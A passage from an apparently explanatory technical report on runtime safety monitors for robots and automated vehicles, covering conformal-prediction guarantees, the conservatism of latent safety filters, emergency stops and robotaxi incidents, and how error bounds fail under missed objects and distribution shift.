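| Waymo, 16 steps | 4.27 | 65.5% | 8.78 | 40.7% |

On the crossroad, the rolling monitor's radius for the shortest window rose about thirtyfold, from 0.21 to 6.67. The network's estimates are usually good, but many episodes contain at least one moment when they are very wrong, and the stronger guarantee has to cover those moments.

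The rolling monitor's radius no longer depends on the length of the formula's window, because its bound covers the largest error in the entire episode. This removes its disadvantage over long windows, and on the Waymo scenes it certified more steps than the semantic-basis monitor for every requirement on the front clearance. Hoxha and colleagues' figures for the crossroad put the semantic-basis monitor slightly ahead, although they write that the rolling monitor regains the advantage in both tests.

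The appropriate guarantee depends on what happens after a mistake. A random-time guarantee may be enough for estimating how often a fleet of vehicles kept its distance, because occasional errors hardly change the total. If a robot brakes only when its monitor does not issue the certificate, however, an error at a single time step can cause a collision.

### Why a 90% guarantee can miss unsafe steps

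In one of the Waymo results, for the requirement that p_s held over the last four steps, the semantic-basis monitor certified 31.9% of the unsafe steps as safe even though it met its 90% guarantee.

The requirement held at 96% of all steps, so 4% were unsafe. The monitor certified 85.0% of all steps, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. The incorrect certificates covered about 1.3% of all steps, which is far below the 10% that the guarantee allows but includes almost a third of the unsafe steps.

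| Monitor and guarantee | Steps certified | False certificates, as a share of all steps | False certificates, as a share of unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic basis, random time | 85.0% | 1.3% | 31.9% |
| Rolling, random time | 71.9% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Baseline, random time | 30.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Semantic basis, whole episode | 52.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rolling, whole episode | 46.1% | 0% | 0% |

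A much worse monitor could have met the same guarantee. If its estimates were accurate at every safe step and far too high at every unsafe one, its bound would be valid 96% of the time, but it would never detect danger. This pattern is plausible because a network trained mostly on safe situations has few examples of unsafe ones to learn from.

When unsafe steps are common, the same guarantee limits false certificates to a smaller share of them. The requirement on p_τ, for example, failed at 38% of steps. The semantic-basis monitor issued more false certificates for this requirement, at about 2.8% of all steps, but these made up only 7.4% of the unsafe steps.

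The whole-episode guarantee eliminated false certificates in these tests but certified far fewer steps. False certificates are still possible in principle, because if fewer than 10% of episodes contain an unsafe step, the bound could fail in exactly those episodes and still meet its target.

A guarantee about unsafe cases has to be calibrated on unsafe cases. Lindemann and colleagues mention earlier work that used conformal prediction to limit the share of unsafe cases that a monitor misses. One way to do this is to collect 99 held-out runs that violated the formula, compute ρ̂ for each, and use the 90th smallest value as the safety margin. A new violating run from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of a ρ̂ above the margin, however rare violations are. The high-recall thresholds for "near" use the same idea.

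Finding enough violations is difficult. If 4% of runs violate the formula, collecting 99 violations takes about 2,500 runs, and a well-designed robot should violate it far less often. Engineers can stage or simulate violations, but then the calibration runs no longer come from the same distribution as the real runs.

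## What conservatism costs

A monitor can meet any limit on missed dangers by never certifying a step as safe, just as a robot can avoid running into anyone by never moving. A fair comparison of two safety checks must therefore measure how much safe behaviour each one rejects at the same rate of missed dangers.

### Measures of lost usefulness

Engineers count the loss per action, per moment or per task.

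| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | refused safe actions as a share of all safe actions | whether the refusals mattered for the task |
| Safe time left undecided | safe steps without a certificate as a share of all safe steps | what the robot did in the meantime |
| Backup activations | share of episodes in which the backup policy took over | whether the intervention was necessary |
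| Goals not reached | failed episodes as a share of those with a reachable goal | why the robot failed |

It is hard to find out whether a refused action was safe, because the refusal prevents the outcome. In a simulator, an engineer can carry out the action anyway and see what happens. On a real robot, the rate of unnecessary refusals usually has to come from recordings made without the filter. The rate also depends on which steps are in the denominator. The certified shares for Hoxha and colleagues' vision monitors, for example, count all steps, so an unsafe step lowers them just as an undecided safe step does.

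Measures of conservatism can disagree. A filter that blocks only 1% of safe actions still keeps the robot from its goal if that 1% includes every way through the only door. The same filter activates the backup policy far more often, and rightly, when the planner often proposes unsafe actions than when it rarely does.

### Why longer windows and more conditions lose more

A plan passes an "always" or "and" formula only if every value clears its margin, so each additional value is another chance to reject a safe plan. Similarly, each extra step gives a classifier another chance to raise a false alarm.

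The minimum also selects the most pessimistic estimate. Suppose the true clearance to the pedestrian is 1.3 m at every step, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The smallest of six estimates is then 1.17 m on average, and the smallest of 100 is 1.05 m. "Eventually" and "or" take a maximum, so extra values make them easier to satisfy, even when they should fail.

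The error bound may also grow with the number of predicted steps. The indirect method of Lindemann and colleagues divides the permitted failure rate among all the steps. If errors are normally distributed and the permitted rate is 5%, the bound for a single step is 1.96 standard deviations. With 200 steps, each may fail only 0.025% of the time, so the bound rises to 3.66 standard deviations. The increase is steeper for networks that make rare but very large errors. Predictions also get worse further ahead, and in the F-16 test the bound was larger at 200 steps ahead than at 50.

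### When different states share a latent state

Even for a one-step requirement, a filter may have to refuse safe actions if the latent state omits something relevant to safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study this loss of safe actions in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. For example, a ball may be rolling down a corridor that is either blocked or clear. If the encoder maps both situations to the same vector, a filter that receives only this vector and the proposed push has to make the same decision in both. To prevent a collision in the blocked corridor, it must also refuse the push in the clear one, where the push is safe.

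An encoder can lose the block even though the camera shows it, because a latent state can be good enough for prediction without it.

A fibre is the set of true states that an encoder maps to one latent state. In earlier work, Mootz and colleagues defined the fibre defect as the most that the true safety value can fall from a chosen reference state on a fibre to any other reachable state on it. If situations with clearances of 2.0 m and 1.2 m share a latent state, and the 2.0 m situation is the reference, the defect is 0.8 m, and a certificate for the reference state would need that much extra safety margin. However, computing the defect requires the true states, and a robot's records often contain only observations, actions and whether each action turned out safe.

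### The overlap measure

Mootz and colleagues can compute their new measure from such records alone. Latent states are lists of continuous numbers, so two recorded states are almost never identical. The researchers therefore group similar latent states into clusters and similar actions into bins, and each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard, an action that led to a failure.

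| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | accept |
| B | 30 | 1 | refuse |
| C | 20 | 9 | refuse |

In this made-up example, 50 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 0.5.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe actions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse without accepting any recorded hazard. To prove this, let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, and with it all aⱼ safe actions in that cell. The refused share is therefore at least

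(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells and accepts all the others reaches this minimum.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If one cell holds everything, the overlap is 1 when there is at least one hazard, and if every action has its own cell, it is 0. A single wrong label can also change the overlap a lot. If the hazard in cell B was a labelling mistake, the overlap in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The measure is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells, but much less useful as an absolute figure.

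### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal. The maze has seven open squares, and a block stands in one of them, chosen at random for each episode. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. Each action is five pushes, and if the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead. An action is a hazard if it makes the ball touch the block or a wall, either during the five pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. The data come from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

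| Design | Where the safety labels enter | Latent state |
|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | only in a classifier on top of the finished world model | 192 numbers |
| Jointly trained latent | in an extra term of the world model's own training loss | 192 numbers |
| Safety latent | in a separate encoder, trained on the labels alone | 20 numbers |

The planner uses the original world model in every case, so only the filter differs. For the main comparison, the researchers trained the same small classifier on each latent state. They set its threshold by conformal calibration on 598 held-out hazards, so that it should accept at most 2% of new hazards.

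They also built 600 scene pairs. The scenes in each pair have the same ball, goal and action, but the block's position differs, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one. All figures in this table are shares between 0 and 1.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
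|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

At nearly the same miss rate, the filter on the safety latent refused about half as many safe actions as the other filters did. The planner latent retained no information about the block. Its filter refused both scenes in 484 of the 600 pairs and accepted both in the other 116.

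That filter still met its 2% target, even though it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Conformal calibration limits the average acceptance rate over all hazards, so the two figures are compatible only if the walls, which never move, caused most of the hazards. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would not notice how much worse the filter did on hazards from the block.

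The safety latent ranked first by overlap at every resolution the researchers tried. With 200 clusters of latent states instead of the table's 100, the overlap fell to 0.84–0.86 for the planner latent, 0.78–0.81 for the jointly trained latent and 0.37 for the safety latent. The trained filters refuse safe actions at rates far below the overlap because they can decide differently within a cell and may miss a few hazards. On the safety latent, a filter with one decision per cell refused 0.42–0.44 of the safe test actions.

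Missing information explains only part of the difference in refusals. When the researchers gave the same small classifier the ball's state and the block's exact position, it refused 0.259 of the safe actions, more than it refused when given the safety latent. Those inputs contain everything relevant, so the classifier must have made poor use of them. A separate encoder trained on the labels seems to help partly because it puts the information in a form that a small classifier can use. Mootz and colleagues caution that their figures compare the classifiers they trained, not the best possible classifier for each latent state.

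### From refused actions to missed goals

In the next experiment, the planner ran with each filter for 150 episodes, 109 of which had a reachable goal. An episode ended when the ball reached the goal or touched an obstacle, or after 60 actions. "Stopped" means the ball did neither within those 60 actions. The first three columns are shares of the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, and the contacts are shares of all 150.

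| Filter | Backup used | Stopped | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True state | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Planner latent | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Safety latent | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, and contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The filter mostly made the ball stop instead of collide, and did not help the planner find a way around the obstacle. The filters on the planner latent and the jointly trained latent rejected about twice as many safe actions in the recorded data, and the loss in goals was even larger, because a planner that keeps proposing the same rejected action stays stuck.

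The safety latent was better on some measures but allowed more contacts. Its filter let 7% of episodes end in a contact, compared with 4% on the planner latent and 1% on the jointly trained latent. A ball that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything. The safety latent also used a different classifier in this experiment, the one trained with its encoder, which refused 19.4% of the safe test actions instead of 16.1%.

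Mootz and colleagues note that all these results come from one environment and one world model. The conformal bound covers the random actions in the recorded data but not the actions a planner chooses, and they leave that extension to future work.

### How strict should the filter be?

Mootz and colleagues report how many safe actions each filter refuses at several miss levels, but do not recommend a level. The right level depends on how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary refusal. This report's own calculation, below, combines their refusal rates with the 16.8% share of hazards. It uses the nominal miss rates, which the filters meet only approximately.

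Out of 1,000 actions, 168 are hazards and 832 are safe. Tightening the miss level from 2% to 0.2% avoids

168 · (0.020 − 0.002) = 3.0 misses.

On the safety latent, the share of safe actions refused rises from 0.161 to 0.280, which adds

832 · (0.280 − 0.161) = 99 refusals.

The change is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than about 33 refusals (99 / 3.0). On the planner latent, the share refused rises from 0.302 to 0.668. That adds 832 · 0.366 = 305 refusals, or about 100 for each miss avoided.

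The same arithmetic gives a price for each smaller step.

| Change in miss level | Extra refusals per miss avoided, safety latent | Extra refusals per miss avoided, planner latent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10% to 5% | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 5% to 2% | 7.8 | 18 |
| 2% to 1% | 22 | 50 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 42 | 152 |
| 0.5% to 0.2% | 54 | 187 |

Each further reduction in misses adds more refusals than the last. If a designer judges a miss to be as bad as 30 refusals, the best of these levels is 1% on the safety latent and 2% on the planner latent. The better encoder therefore justifies a stricter filter at the same weighting of misses against refusals.

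Avoiding each miss would require many more refusals in a safer environment. If only 1.68% of actions were hazards and the refusal rates stayed the same, tightening from 2% to 0.2% on the safety latent would add about 390 refusals per miss avoided, because there would be fewer hazards to catch and more safe actions to refuse. The 0.2% threshold is also set by a single data point, the lowest score among the 598 calibration hazards. Finally, the calculation weights all refusals equally, although one extra braking manoeuvre is only a nuisance, while 60 in a row prevent the ball from arriving.

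### What to do with an undecided verdict

So far, the robot has braked after every refusal. When the verdict is undecided, it has other options, each suited to a different cause of doubt.

| Response | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | the danger comes from the robot's own motion | other things keep moving, or need the space |
| Slow down | the error grows with speed, or the robot needs time | someone else sets the closing speed |
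| Observe again | the error is random, or something hides the view | the error is constant, or time is short |
| Ask a person | the situation is outside the designers' rules | the answer is slow, or many robots ask at once |
| Use a backup policy | the backup is safe from the present state | nobody has checked it from that state |

Knowing which part of the formula is undecided helps in choosing a response. If the robot's distances to the pedestrian and the goal may each be wrong by 0.2 m, it certainly keeps the required distance from the pedestrian, and only its arrival at the goal is in doubt. The robot should then carry on and measure again from closer up, since stopping would ensure that it misses the goal.

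Slowing down may not be enough when the clearance is in doubt. In the error budget for the clearance, a robot driving at 0.7 m/s towards someone walking at 1.4 m/s needed a margin of 0.39 m and had only 0.30 m. If the robot stops, the gap can still shrink at 1.4 m/s. The movement term falls from 0.21 m to 0.14 m and the total to 0.32 m, which is still more than 0.30 m, so a plan with the same predicted clearances remains undecided. Stopping also doesn't prevent the pedestrian from walking up to the robot.

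Taking more measurements reduces random error but not a constant calibration offset. If 0.2 m is two standard deviations of the measurement error, averaging four independent measurements halves it to 0.1 m, which would be enough to determine whether the robot reaches its goal. Waiting for more data also leaves less time to respond, and a car at 15 m/s travels 15 m each second.

A backup policy needs its own safety argument. Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup, started there, avoids failure for a set number of steps and ends in a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. If the robot refuses an action in a recoverable state and follows the backup for one step, the next state is also recoverable, because the robot is further along the same safe run. In the maze, the ball came to rest without any later contact in all 2,500 braking runs that the researchers checked.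 The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. This holds for a ball at rest in an empty maze but not for a car stopped on a busy road, because the traffic around the car keeps moving.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

Regulations require an automated car that can no longer drive safely to bring itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this state has only the least risk possible in the circumstances and may not be safe. The right kind of stop depends on the setting. The British standards body BSI, in its definition *Minimal risk condition*, contrasts a motorway car with a minor sensor fault, which might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, with a slow shuttle whose forward lidar is damaged, which might halt at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society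 (2022) describes a proposal to rank possible stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in travel lanes in San Francisco's North Beach, blocking its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over but still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a car in Austin stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. A list of incidents cannot show how often such stops occur or how many collisions the same caution prevented. Caution is also not always the cause. The "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* includes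 cars that drove straight into emergency scenes as well as cars that blocked ambulances.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what can happen when many self-driving cars need human help at once. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request human confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. Stanford CIS observed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed the company's inability to help so many cars at once and thought it should have suspended the service earlier.

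Human support therefore has to cope with errors that share a cause. Ten operators who each need 30 seconds per request can together handle 20 requests a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 80 a minute, however good the operators are. Planning for such peaks requires data on normal demand, which is hard to obtain. US Senator Ed Markey (2026) reports that seven companies refused to tell him how often their remote staff intervene.

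The individual decisions are difficult as well. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car may have stopped. The operator has to work out the reason, check whether it still applies, and choose between leaving the car where it is, returning it to traffic and letting it "limp" to a better place. The operator may have to do this after a long period with nothing to do, and with incomplete data from the car. Kröger and Brettin conclude that mistakes are likely, though experience should make them rarer.

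### Overcautious robots and cars

Robots in crowds have a similar problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a planner judges every path forward unsafe and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives one cause. If the planner avoids everywhere that each nearby person might go, there can be no free space left.

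More accurate prediction does not necessarily prevent freezing, since even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze if its planner ignored that people make room for one another and for robots. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze. This lowered the freezing rate in tests but could not eliminate freezing without people's cooperation.

A robot's performance drops well before the robot freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one study in which performance became three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until 0.55. Counting only complete stops would miss most of this loss.

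A common worry about cars is that braking suddenly for imaginary dangers causes rear-end collisions. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving systems in simulation, among traffic that replayed recorded movements. Of the 200 vehicle collisions that were not the automated car's fault, 98% were rear-end collisions, but the car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of them. When the simulated traffic could react, such collisions fell by an average of 0.28 per episode. Most of them evidently happened because the replayed cars could not brake, so they are poor evidence of overcautious driving.

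Caution in one situation does not imply safety in another. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the driving software Autoware behind a vehicle that partly blocked its lane. There were no collisions, and in 98% of the runs in which the car stopped, it stopped more than 5.6 m away, which the test classifies as ultra-conservative. In another test that did produce collisions, the car usually reacted within 1.5 s but braked at 0.5 m/s² or less, however hard it needed to brake, and a wider margin behind parked vehicles would not have corrected that.

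### Strict margins and disabled safeguards

The argument for strict margins is that a robot can usually retry an action it wrongly refused but can't undo a serious collision. Designers also know little about a new system's rare errors, and they can relax a strict margin once they have more data. Waymo, for example, describes its confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment that it is now adapting to a larger fleet.

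The opposing argument is that people switch off safeguards that irritate them. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covered in the Los Angeles Times (2018), Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final NTSB report describes a rule called action suppression. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that engineers had added the rule to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking, the system held back the brakes for one second. During that second it alerted the human driver, who began braking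 only after the impact.

Besides false alarms, another cause was that the software discarded an object's previous movements whenever it reclassified the object, which made the object's path harder to predict. But the delay shows how a safeguard against false alarms can disable protection against collisions.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had six successive manual systems to warn pilots of an impending crash, and that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. But early warnings explain only part of the failure, because no warning could help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

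The replacement, Auto GCAS, pulls the aircraft up by itself. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because the system can't recover an aircraft if the pilot has switched it off. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Part of this success must come from automatic control, which the earlier warning systems lacked. Acting late enough not to annoy pilots is reasonable only if the system's errors are small.

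A small calculation shows how little disabling it takes to cancel the benefit of a strict filter. Suppose one filter accepts 2% of hazards and always stays on. Another accepts 0.2%, but people switch it off for a share q of the time, during which every hazard passes. The stricter filter lets through more hazards if

0.002 · (1 − q) + q > 0.02,

which is true once q exceeds about 1.8%. An engineer who tightens a margin should therefore record how often people override or disable the filter, and include those periods in its miss rate.

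Designers don't always have to choose between fewer refusals and fewer misses. The filter in *When World Models Lie* becomes more cautious when the world model's recent predictions have been poor. A better encoder reduces refusals without loosening the miss level. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the filter on the safety latent refused 28.0% of safe actions at a miss level of 0.2%, while the filter on the planner latent refused 30.2% at a miss level of 2%.

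## When the error bound does not hold

A safety margin works only while the errors stay within the bound used to choose it. With a bound of 0.1 m, the robot accepts its plan because ρ̂ is 0.15, but the plan may be unsafe if the error is actually 0.3 m. Errors can exceed their bound for several reasons, and a wider margin helps with only some of them.

### Missing objects

Suppose a pedestrian stands 0.5 m from the robot and the perception system fails to detect them. The nearest person it does detect is 5 m away, so the learned predicate returns a clearance of 5 m. The grounding error is 4.5 m, even if the system measures the distance to each detected person to the centimetre. Clearance is the minimum distance over everyone present, so missing the nearest person raises it to the distance of the next nearest. If nobody else is there, the result may be as large as the sensor's range.

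A robot with a 4.5 m margin would have to stay 5.5 m away from everyone it detects, and it could still hit someone it doesn't detect.

In such cases, a single run can sharply change the bound from conformal calibration. In the earlier example, the 90th smallest error from 99 runs set the bound. If nine of those runs contain a missed pedestrian, their errors are the nine largest, and the bound might still be 0.2 m. If a tenth run also contained one, the bound would rise to several metres. The guarantee is valid either way, but the smaller bound does not cover the errors from missed pedestrians, and the larger one is too large to use.

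Counting missed objects separately is clearer. If the system misses a relevant pedestrian in 2% of runs, and the distance bound fails in at most 5% of the other runs, the total failure rate is at most 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.05, or 6.9%, and only better detection can reduce the 2%.

A second sensor can reduce missed detections. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 100 and a lidar misses one in 50, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 5,000 cases, provided their failures are independent. Heavy rain affects both, so the real rate is probably higher. Where something blocks the view, the robot can measure its clearance to the nearest place where a person could be hiding. It will then reject many safe plans near parked vans, and this method does not protect against failing to recognise someone in plain view.

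A monitor's guarantee may not cover this problem. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) assumes that its STL monitor receives the exact position of every obstacle, to study monitoring separately from object detection.

### Quantities that the sensors do not show

Some requirements concern a quantity that the images do not show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the robot is violating the requirement now. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it has happened but are not enough to predict it.

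To study estimation gaps, the researchers had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72 °C, but the robot's usual policy left the pan there, so the safety filter had to lift it in time. A thermal camera measured the temperature, while a colour camera showed only whether the wax had visibly melted. The researchers trained three world models on 180 recordings, one of which received only colour images but also had to reconstruct the thermal images during training.

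| | Colour only | Colour and thermal | Colour input, trained to reconstruct both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty about safety that the input removes | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| F1 score of predictions 16 steps ahead | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
| Pan lifted, out of 20 trials | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Thermal brightness when the filter stepped in (limit 0.75) | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

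The first row shows an estimate of how much an image reveals about whether the wax is too hot. This estimate gives a clearer warning than accuracy does. The colour images removed only 22% of the uncertainty, even though a simple classifier using them was right 87% of the time. Accuracy is also misleading for the predictions. The colour-only model was right 83% of the time, but always predicting "safe" would have been right about 90% of the time, because only about 10% of the outcomes were unsafe.

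Training with thermal images enabled the world model to predict that lifting the pan cools the wax, so the third filter learned to lift the pan. But its timing was still poor because the colour images contained no more information than before. The filter lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

A simulation shows how an estimation gap can make a filter harmful. A vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but burn marks appear in the colour image only after it leaves. The filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle in the hot region, so the marks never appeared and the vehicle overheated. A filter using thermal images drove the vehicle out in time.

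In the experiment on the prediction gap, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows spilled rice clearly, but not whether the bottle contains any. A tactile sensor on the gripper gives some evidence of whether it does. In more than half of 50 spills from a full bottle, the colour-only model had given a spill probability below 0.2. The model with touch did so once.

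Kim and colleagues then used the 50 spills to calibrate the highest predicted probability at which the robot may continue, aiming to miss at most 12% of spills. The limit was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

| | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: rice spilled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: robot allowed to pour | 18% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. Both filters came close to the 12% target, but the colour-only filter did so by refusing nearly every pour. It treated full and empty bottles almost alike because the images contained little information to distinguish them. Calibration can make such a filter safe, but recovering the lost pours then requires better sensing.

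### When conditions change

Conformal calibration loses its guarantee when new conditions, such as fog, make large errors more common than they were in the calibration runs, even if the sensors show everything relevant. For example, if errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation grows by half, a bound that failed 10% of the time now fails 27% of the time.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, enlarge the margin to allow for a stated amount of change. One way to measure the change is the total variation distance s, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to the same event. If a bound fails with probability 5% under the old conditions and s is 0.05, it fails with probability at most 10% under the new ones. An engineer who wants a failure rate of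 δ therefore calibrates for δ − s. With K recorded errors, the general method reduces to taking error number

⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + s)⌉

in order of size. For δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Allowed change s | Which of 99 errors sets the bound | Fewest runs for a finite bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90th smallest | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95th smallest | 19 |
| 0.09 | 99th smallest (the largest) | 99 |
| 0.10 | none | no number is enough |

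The last row shows a fundamental limit of the method. If the change can be as large as the permitted failure rate, all the added probability could fall on arbitrarily large errors, so no finite margin is guaranteed to cover them.

Zhao and colleagues added noise to the recorded altitude of a simulated F-16, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. They estimated the shift s at 0.142 and allowed a failure rate of 20%. With 2,000 calibration runs, the formula sets the margin at the 1,885th smallest error, compared with the 1,601st if the shift is ignored. When they calibrated the robustness degree directly, only the larger margin reached the intended 80% coverage.

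The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to carry a box past an inspector at low speed. Shifting the range of starting positions by 1 cm along each axis gave an estimated s of 0.051, about a quarter of the permitted 20% failure rate. Some of that estimate may be sampling noise, but a small physical change can evidently use up much of that rate.

The earlier version of the method that calibrates predicted states divided the failure rate among the time steps, so it would require an even smaller s. With 13 predicted steps, s would have to stay below 0.2/13, or about 0.015. The new version scales the errors and ranks the largest one from each run, as Hoxha and colleagues' monitors do, so a single bound covers all the steps and s only has to stay below 0.2.

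All of this requires a value for s before the robot enters the new conditions. The researchers estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but an engineer who already has 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on them instead. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to groups of drones, one of which may deliberately depart from the normal control strategy, in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They acknowledge that s is often unknown in practice and is a setting for making the monitor more cautious. The guarantee then depends on an unchecked value of s.

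The change can also be too large for the method to handle. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the method failed more often than the permitted 10% under every new condition.

### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no limit on the change. It compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the bound as it goes. If the bound failed, the method aims for a lower failure rate at the next step, and if it held, for a slightly higher one:

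δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the long-run target, δₜ is the rate that sets the current bound, eₜ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With Lin and colleagues' values of δ = 0.1 and η = 0.005, each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. One failure therefore balances nine successes, which keeps the long-run failure rate near 10% whatever the source of the errors.

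The tests used a simulated car that steers down a hallway using 21 laser rays, and a simulated race car that had trained with one other car on the track. The monitor predicted the next five time steps and raised an alarm if the robustness degree might become negative. Each cell gives the monitor's recall for violations, then its precision.

| New condition | Ordinary conformal | Adaptive | Adaptive, with retraining |
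|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser rays missing | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Noisy laser readings | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Five other cars | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

Adapting the margin did not improve recall when rays were missing. The large gain came from retraining the predictor on runs where its error had been high, so by then it had seen the new condition. In the other two tests, the adaptive margin predicted more violations but also raised more false alarms. Retraining removed some of those false alarms.

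### Reacting to a world model's errors

A world model's predictions can also drift from reality within a single run. *When World Models Lie* applies the adaptive method to a latent safety filter. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image. Recent distances set the radius of a ball around the next predicted latent state. The filter searches this ball for the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to override the robot's action.

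The researchers cap the radius because a large ball would include vectors that don't correspond to any real situation. They set the cap from recorded runs, and the filter keeps the radius at the cap until it has enough data of its own.

The paper compares this filter with others that assess a world model's reliability indirectly. One of these, UNISafe, trains several prediction networks and treats large differences between their predictions as a sign of danger. In a simulation, a slippery patch made a car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions were all wrong but remained similar, and the car collided. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether successive safety values are consistent, but values learned from the same wrong model can be consistent too. The observed prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and the new filter steered the car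 away from the obstacle.

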